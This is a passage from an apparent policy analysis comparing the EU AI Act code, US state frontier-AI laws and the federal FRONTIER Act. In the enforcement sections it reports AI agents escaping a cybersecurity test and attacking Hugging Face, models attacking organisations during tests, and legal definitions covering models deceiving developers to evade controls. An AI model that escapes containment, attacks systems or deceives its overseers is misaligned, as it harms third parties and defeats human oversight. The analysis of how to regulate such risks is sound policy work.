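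For example, a company might define three tiers for cyberattacks. A first-tier model helps beginners use known attack methods, a second-tier model finds new software weaknesses with a skilled person's help, and a third-tier model can break into a well-defended network alone. The company might decide to release a second-tier model only if it can block dangerous requests, and never to release a third-tier model. A competitor could set the line between the second and third tiers higher, or judge weaker safeguards adequate, and still follow the code if it could justify its choice.

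On this central question, both the code and the draft standard for high-risk systems require the company to set criteria, and neither sets a level. A later section discusses whether anybody could set one. Under the code, a company normally has to send the AI Office a report on a model by the time it releases the model, but the Office, unlike Britain's offshore regulator, does not have to accept the company's case before the release.

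The code is more specific about outside evaluation and incident reporting. It sets out when a company must bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for cases such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe. It also sets deadlines for reporting an incident, counted from when the company learns of it, so an official can easily check whether a report was on time. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

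### Why the code was ready years earlier

Part of the explanation is the number and variety of firms. The high-risk requirements apply to thousands of providers in fields from border control to surgery, while perhaps a dozen companies train models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also already published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards they would add at each one. The chairs could compare these policies, adopt the better parts and ask for more. For most high-risk systems, JTC 21 had nothing comparable to work from.

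The chairs of the code listened to comments but decided on the wording themselves, while JTC 21 needed agreement among experts from competing firms and different countries. The code also had a firm deadline. If the chairs had failed, companies would have faced the duties in August 2025 without a code and might have had to accept rules written by the Commission. The Commission had a similar power over the high-risk standards, but the effort to save them began only after their original due date had passed.

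Finally, the code had less legal effect than a harmonised standard. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law throughout the EU, so the Commission has to check the standard closely. EU judges have added to the pressure for close checks by treating such standards as part of EU law, in a 2016 case about building materials and again in 2024. A code that gives no presumption can be published sooner and corrected later.

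The speed of drafting made the code somewhat less legitimate. Neither elected lawmakers nor the thousand participants voted on its content, and the companies that would have to follow it had closer access to the chairs than most other people had. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could give a code general legal force across the EU through a formal procedure involving the member states. The Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect, and the Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

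The standards route has similar problems, though it looks more democratic because national bodies take part and vote. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. The Commission replied by pointing to the recognised role of the standards bodies and its own review of the results. Skipping the final vote would weaken the process's main claim to legitimacy. Anyone can download the code for free, whereas standards bodies normally hold the copyright in their texts and sell them.

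The finished standards will probably describe procedures, documents and tests more precisely than the code does, which would make them more useful to a small firm that wants instructions. It is harder to say which route is stricter. The code names the dangers that companies must examine, but a company can decline to sign it. The standards are also voluntary, and the duties they support will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

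### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. A panel of sixty independent scientists supports the Office, which has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

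The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

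By then the Office had a harder problem, because in July OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 agents took part. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these attacks, because it exempts research and testing before a model is on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during the test itself but does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

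That interpretation is untested and could fail in court, since a model that escapes has not been offered for sale. The Commission could also argue that a company with poor control of its tests is not managing systemic risk across a model's life, as the code expects. This argument would be stronger against signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic than against a company that never signed, and it would fit models already on sale better than a model that exists only in the laboratory.

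Reporting has proved unreliable as well. On 6 November the Office sent further questions to both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A five-day limit is easy to check once a breach is known, but it does not help when the company has not noticed the breach.

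The AI Office has few independent means of checking what providers tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Omnibus requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" but gives no figure. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office also now supervises most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, which adds to its work.

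By December 2026 the Office had announced no fines or formal proceedings under these powers. The Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

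## American state laws on frontier AI

In the European Union, a company with a powerful general-purpose model has a legal duty to reduce systemic risk, though it largely decides for itself how far to reduce it. American states have tried similar broad duties and backed away from them. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and Colorado replaced another before it took effect. The frontier AI laws that states have passed instead require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. Some members of Congress want a federal law to override these state laws.

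### California's vetoed duty of care

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep such a model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill also contained more specific requirements. For instance, a developer would have had to be able to shut its model down completely, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

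The duty of care was a goal set directly for firms, like the one in Britain's 1974 Act. AI companies and investors objected that nobody could know in advance what care was reasonable for such a new technology, and that a court would decide with hindsight after a disaster. The bill did list factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with other developers'. Supporters added that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. If so, the duty would have changed little, except that the attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

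In Britain, inspectors and codes of practice spelled out what the broad duty required. An early draft of SB 1047 would have created a state agency to issue guidance to developers. Lawmakers removed the agency in August 2024, after AI companies including Anthropic asked for changes, and kept only a small board with narrower tasks. This made the bill less burdensome but also removed the body that could have addressed the complaint about vagueness.

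Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its thresholds. He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was right that computing power is a crude stand-in for danger, but a developer knows how much it is using during training and may not learn what the model can do until much later. The bill would also have let the state change the computing threshold from 2027 without a new statute, which answers part of his objection.

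### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. The Act also centered on a duty of reasonable care, but it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophes. Companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They also had to assess their systems' effects and disclose certain information.

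Colorado lawmakers postponed the start of the state's AI Act from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Act. It argued in part that the Act was unconstitutionally vague because it left the attorney general to define key terms by regulation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). That month the attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act while the state worked on regulations and considered replacing it, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law*.

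The replacement came on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the vagueness claim. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead keep records, tell people when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about them, and respect certain consumer rights. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, told reporters that it had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

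The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) discusses the possibility that xAI's lawsuit will delay it. An agency still has to fill in details. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed the attorney general in the autumn to revise his proposed regulations, partly because companies would have so little time to prepare. More than two years after Colorado acted, nobody had yet had to comply with either version of the law.

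### Publish a plan and follow it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should govern AI. Their report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener wrote its findings into a new bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

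New York made a similar change in a single year. The legislature's original RAISE Act would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one modelled on California's and left out the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which also follows California's model but requires an audit.

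All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
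| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Each state's attorney general enforces these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for a company with more. The EU's fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

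The revenue test also leaves a gap. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very capable model and sell almost nothing. It would still have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

### Precise procedures and an open level of safety

Sorting the clauses shows how the three laws differ from SB 1047.

| Clause | Goal or rule | Who supplies the content |
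|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against critical harm (SB 1047 only) | Goal | Courts, after the fact |
| Publish a safety framework covering listed topics | Rule | The legislature lists the topics |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards to match | Open | The company |
| Follow the framework | Rule | The company, by writing the framework |
| Report critical safety incidents by a deadline | Rule | The legislature, through its definitions |
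| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Mostly a rule | The legislature, with courts deciding what is material |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois only) | Rule | The legislature, with the auditor choosing the method |

The listed topics include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using them internally. An outsider can easily check whether a framework covers these topics and whether the company reviewed it within the past year. But none of the three laws sets a level of risk that the company may not exceed.

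Suppose two companies test whether their models help beginners with a laboratory task relevant to making biological weapons. Without AI, 5 per cent of beginners succeed. The first company's framework forbids release if the model raises this figure above 10 per cent, while the second company's limit is 30 per cent. Each trains a model that raises it to 20 per cent. The first company would break the law by releasing its model and the second would not, although the models are equally dangerous.

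The first company could also change its limit to 30 per cent before the release. New York, Illinois and California would all require it to publish the new framework and a justification within thirty days. Or it could have avoided the problem by promising to release models only when it judged the safeguards sufficient. The duty to follow their own frameworks therefore gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Publicity gives them a reason to be specific, as does the EU's code of practice, under which signatories are expected to define measurable tiers of risk.

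A North Sea operator also writes its own safety case, but HSE has to accept it before the platform can run. California, New York and Illinois do not require an official to accept a developer's framework. The Illinois audit partly fills this gap. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within thirty days of receiving it. Under the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. But an auditor who found that the second company had followed its 30 per cent limit would not have to decide whether the limit was too high.

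The audit clause requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial records, but developers' safety frameworks are only a few years old, so the clause leaves the first auditors to work out much of the method themselves.

The states otherwise delegate little to agencies. In California, officials can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have let the state change the bill's threshold by regulation. New York is the main exception. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to issue rules implementing the law and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Developers must pay the office's costs. The office could probably require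 developers to report near misses. A rule limiting how dangerous a model may be would be harder to defend, because the office's extra power concerns information.

This design avoids the delays that held up the Clean Air Act and the EU's high-risk standards, but it does so by leaving out the hardest decision. A developer in California could read its duties in the statute three months before they began.

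### The first year of enforcement

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

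The dispute shows a weakness of rules that companies write for themselves. Someone has to interpret the framework, and the company knows best what it meant and what its tests found. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case a watchdog noticed the problem because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the model, so transparency partly substituted for inspections.

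The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much more serious test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company at the start of October (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that every major laboratory has the same problem and that it has published detailed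 reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Press accounts describe the suit as resting on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and do not mention a claim for penalties under SB 53. Both are older and broader than SB 53. The competition law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter to the case. Schoenbrod used a similar ban, on "unfair methods of competition", to show how a rule can turn into a general mandate. AI companies and investors had objected that SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was too vague, but the words the attorney general now relies on are at least as vague. A court has yet to decide whether they cover the testing of an AI model.

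One reason may be the definition of a critical safety incident, which is nearly the same in all three states. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Nobody died when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so whether the law covered the attack depends largely on how a court would read the clause on deception.

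OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. SB 53's definitions were precise but did not cover a kind of incident that occurred within seven months of the law taking effect. How quickly California amends the law will be a useful test of whether a state legislature can correct a statute faster than Congress, which took decades to correct the Delaney clause.

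### A market in private regulators

None of the three laws makes anyone responsible for deciding whether a company's limits are strict enough. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose dividing that responsibility between government and private regulators. They first published the idea in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed requirements for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

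Under their proposal, the law would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. Each private regulator would decide how its clients should achieve them, perhaps by writing rules, running tests or installing monitoring software, and would compete with the others for clients. The government would check the results, and a regulator whose clients fell short could lose its licence.

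This is an outcome-based mandate that delegates the writing of detailed requirements to private regulators. A private regulator could pay engineers more than an agency can and revise a test without notice and comment. Companies could choose their regulator, so one that demanded useless paperwork would lose business. Elected officials would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, a pressure that New Zealand's private building certifiers also faced. Hadfield and Clark argue that a lenient regulator would attract clients at first, but would lose its licence and go out of business once those clients had bad results. For this to work, the government must revoke the licence of a firm on which large companies depend, and keep enough competitors in the market to replace it. So few companies train the most capable models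 that the market might support only two or three regulators, each heavily dependent on every client.

Government could also become dependent on the private regulators it licenses. If those regulators employ most of the people who understand the tests, officials will have to rely on their advice about which outcomes are realistic. The private regulators would then capture the agency, rather than AI companies capturing it directly.

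Paying regulators for results would not necessarily help. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). In their model, rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour fails, because companies adjust to the effort regulators put in, and regulators then have little reason to develop better tests. It works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the money from any that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This result is theoretical and assumes that the government can find out what a regulator missed.

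That assumption is the most serious problem for frontier AI. Self-driving cars crash often enough for officials to compare regulators within a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lenient regulator has ten clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a strict regulator's clients each have a hundredth of that chance. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the lenient regulator's clients would cause a catastrophe in ten years. The two regulators would then have identical records, and the lenient one would probably have more clients. The government would have to judge them by other measures, such as test results or smaller incidents. A later section examines whether such measures are good enough.

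### What California enacted

California's SB 813 resembled this proposal when it was introduced in February 2025. The attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to develop safety standards and certify AI models (summarised in BillTrack50's *CA SB813*). Certification would have given a developer a legal presumption in its favour if someone sued over harm from the model, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Certification was voluntary even then, but this legal protection would have been a strong incentive to seek it. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

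Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates no commission and gives no presumption. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider each applicant's expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. A verifier may take payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports.

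Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy regulation and have the government set the outcomes. SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the state sets no level of safety for verifiers to use. Verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods in their applications. The agency may judge whether these are competent, but the law gives it no results to compare them against. Verifiers cannot order a company to do anything. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

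The changes weakened the original bill but also removed some of its dangers. If a certificate had protected developers in court, they would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient verifier, and an injured person would have had to contend with the verifier's mistake as well as the company's. Under the final law, a court can give a careless audit little weight. But few companies may volunteer for an audit that offers so little protection, and those that do are likely to be the ones that are already careful.

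On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The registry and SB 813 could be most useful to other states, because Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028 and has no list of approved auditors. California's agency has until that same day to publish its criteria, so developers in Illinois may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

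## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal proposals

California, New York and Illinois let each developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set one national goal and require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether they meet it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

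The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the pair had released in June. They split the draft by subject because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bills on research and technology cleared the Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a full House vote in December.

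### Rules for developers, a goal for their safeguards

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
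| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

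Most of these duties are rules by Schoenbrod's test. Anyone with a company's accounts and training records could tell which tier it belongs to, and checking whether it reported an incident on time only requires comparing dates. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework thirty days late could cost $30 million.

Two of the bill's rules improve on the state laws. The federal middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, so it would reach many of the well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses. The top tier would still miss some, since a company that spent $20 billion over three years and earned $4 billion would not need a verifier. The federal definition of a critical safety incident also includes any "loss of control" of a model, whereas the states count a loss of control only if it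 kills or injures someone. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control" or set rules for how developers must confine a model during tests. In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pushed to add such rules, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

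The goal appears in the definitions as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches that level if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

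This goal avoids one fault of the Clean Air Act, because verifiers and officials could openly weigh risk against benefit. But it is weaker than the British test of what is reasonably practicable. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the benefits outweigh the risk. A further safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $80 billion. A British employer would have to buy the safeguard, because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would meet the goal without the safeguard.

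A strict verifier could reply that precautions only "ensure" a favourable balance if they leave a wide margin for error. The definition does not settle this, or whether a company's own profits count as benefits. It also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful.

### Who would judge whether a model is safe enough

The developer would judge first, writing its own framework, choosing its own risk thresholds and deciding whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objected that this leaves companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems to weigh the costs and benefits.

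A very large developer would then have its verifier check that judgment. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to report to both the developer and the government at least every six months. Its assessment would also cover models the company uses only internally. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but this verifier would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

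Suppose a verifier finds that a model's safeguards against helping bioweapon makers are inadequate and recommends a better filter. The developer has fourteen days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. If it replies that the filter would annoy too many customers, the verifier has seven days to give its opinion of that reply. Within thirty days of receiving the original assessment, the developer must send the government a report that includes this opinion. It must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the assessment, but it may then go on selling the model.

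The bill doesn't make it illegal to miss the goal. Under the part on verification, a developer can be fined for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, withholding a report or misleading the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office accurately calls the goal a benchmark for the verifier's assessment. One clause requires the government to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that clause is in the section on regulating verifiers, and a developer would have a good argument that it does not allow officials to order changes to a model.

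A company that ignored its verifier would still face some pressure from publicity. The published assessment could also help anyone who later sued it for negligence, because the bill leaves general state law in place. Fathom (2026), the organisation behind California's SB 813, welcomed the single public standard but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

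The government would influence the level of safety mainly through licensing. Before licensing a verifier, officials would have to find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. They would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception is fair, but it may encourage verifiers to list every minor worry, making serious ones harder to spot.

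This arrangement resembles the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed. But their market relies on outcomes that the government can check, and officials cannot observe whether a model's benefits exceed its catastrophic risk. A verifier also could not block any action by a client. Clients would choose and pay their verifiers, as New Zealand's developers chose their building certifiers. The bill would require officials to write rules on conflicts of interest and the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers were independent.

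The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, insurers and qualified firms might stay out of the market, just as insurers stopped covering New Zealand's certifiers. But this protection leaves verifiers with little reason to resist a client other than the risk of losing their licence.

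### The power to stop a model

The bill gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need a verifier. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

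A provisional order would take effect as soon as the government served it on the developer and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could issue one without warning if the danger left no time for one. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have about five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Anyone who defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

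The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because catastrophic risk itself means a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the Secretary could read the definition to cover any model that currently carries such a chance. A developer would answer that "imminent" must narrow the term, or Congress would have left it out. Fathom assumes the narrower meaning in its complaint, and after *Loper Bright* a court would have to decide for itself which reading is right.

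The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could act against that official's advice. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment using only methods the department had already published, but the bill does not require it to publish any. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A hostile Secretary could therefore shut down a company's model for weeks on weak evidence. The bill partly guards against this by requiring notice to Congress within three days.

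The bill gives only the Secretary the power to issue an emergency order, and it would make that order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who is timid or friendly to developers could do nothing.

### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations by notice and comment. The first would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The second would govern how verifiers obtain and keep licences and what their assessments must include. The third would specify which changes to a model require a new public report and which changes to a framework a developer must justify. By the same date, the office would have to set up confidential channels for reporting incidents.

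Section 4 of the bill lists nine topics that developers' frameworks must cover, so developers would know much of their duty even if the regulations were late. The regulations' minimum requirements might also be hard to enforce. Trahan's office describes them as binding on frameworks, but section 4 does not mention them, and its penalty covers only violations of "this section". A developer that covered the nine topics and ignored the regulations could argue that it owed no penalty. Congress could fix this with a one-sentence amendment.

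The verifiers depend much more on the Under Secretary. A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year after the office first licenses one with room for a client. The bill sets no date for that licence, so the duty would never begin if the office never licensed anyone. If the president signs the bill on 1 January, the regulations are due at the end of June. If they appear on time and the first licence takes six months, the duty to have a verifier begins by the end of the second year. If the regulations instead take 511 days, the average that Gersen and O'Connell found, they appear in May of the second year. With the same six months for licensing, the duty then begins around November of the third year.

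The rules that Congress wrote itself would mostly start on schedule, while any check on the goal would wait for the regulator. A large developer would therefore gain from every month of delay in licensing, and could prolong the delay by submitting long comments on the draft regulations and then challenging them in court. Congress created the opposite incentive for toxic air pollutants in 1990, when a late standard exposed plants to unpredictable case-by-case limits. A fallback rule would remove the advantage of delay, for example by having the Secretary appoint a temporary verifier for each large developer if no licence existed after eighteen months.

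### An office in one line

The average of 511 days comes from agencies that already had staff. The Under Secretary's office does not exist yet, and the bill would create it only through a definition. Under that definition, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of running their register.

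The June draft was much more generous. It gave most of these duties to the director of the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The director could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale, and the fees would have been broader. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate law, but an authorisation helps the committees that control spending judge how large an office Congress has in mind, and the July bill does not include one.

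This weakness affects the quality of decisions as well as their speed. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether a verifier's methods are adequate, and would need staff who understand those methods at least as well as the applicants do. HSE's specialists could challenge an oil company's estimate of an explosion, but an under-staffed office would tend to accept whatever a plausible verifier proposed. The EPA's record shows that a deadline does not make up for a lack of staff.

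### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The stated aim is to cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. In setting the thresholds, the office would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency".

Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today to be able to plan a serious cyberattack, and in three years better methods produce an equally able model with 2 × 10²⁵. The second model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no obligations under the Act. The Under Secretary would have to consider the improvement but could not lower the threshold in response.

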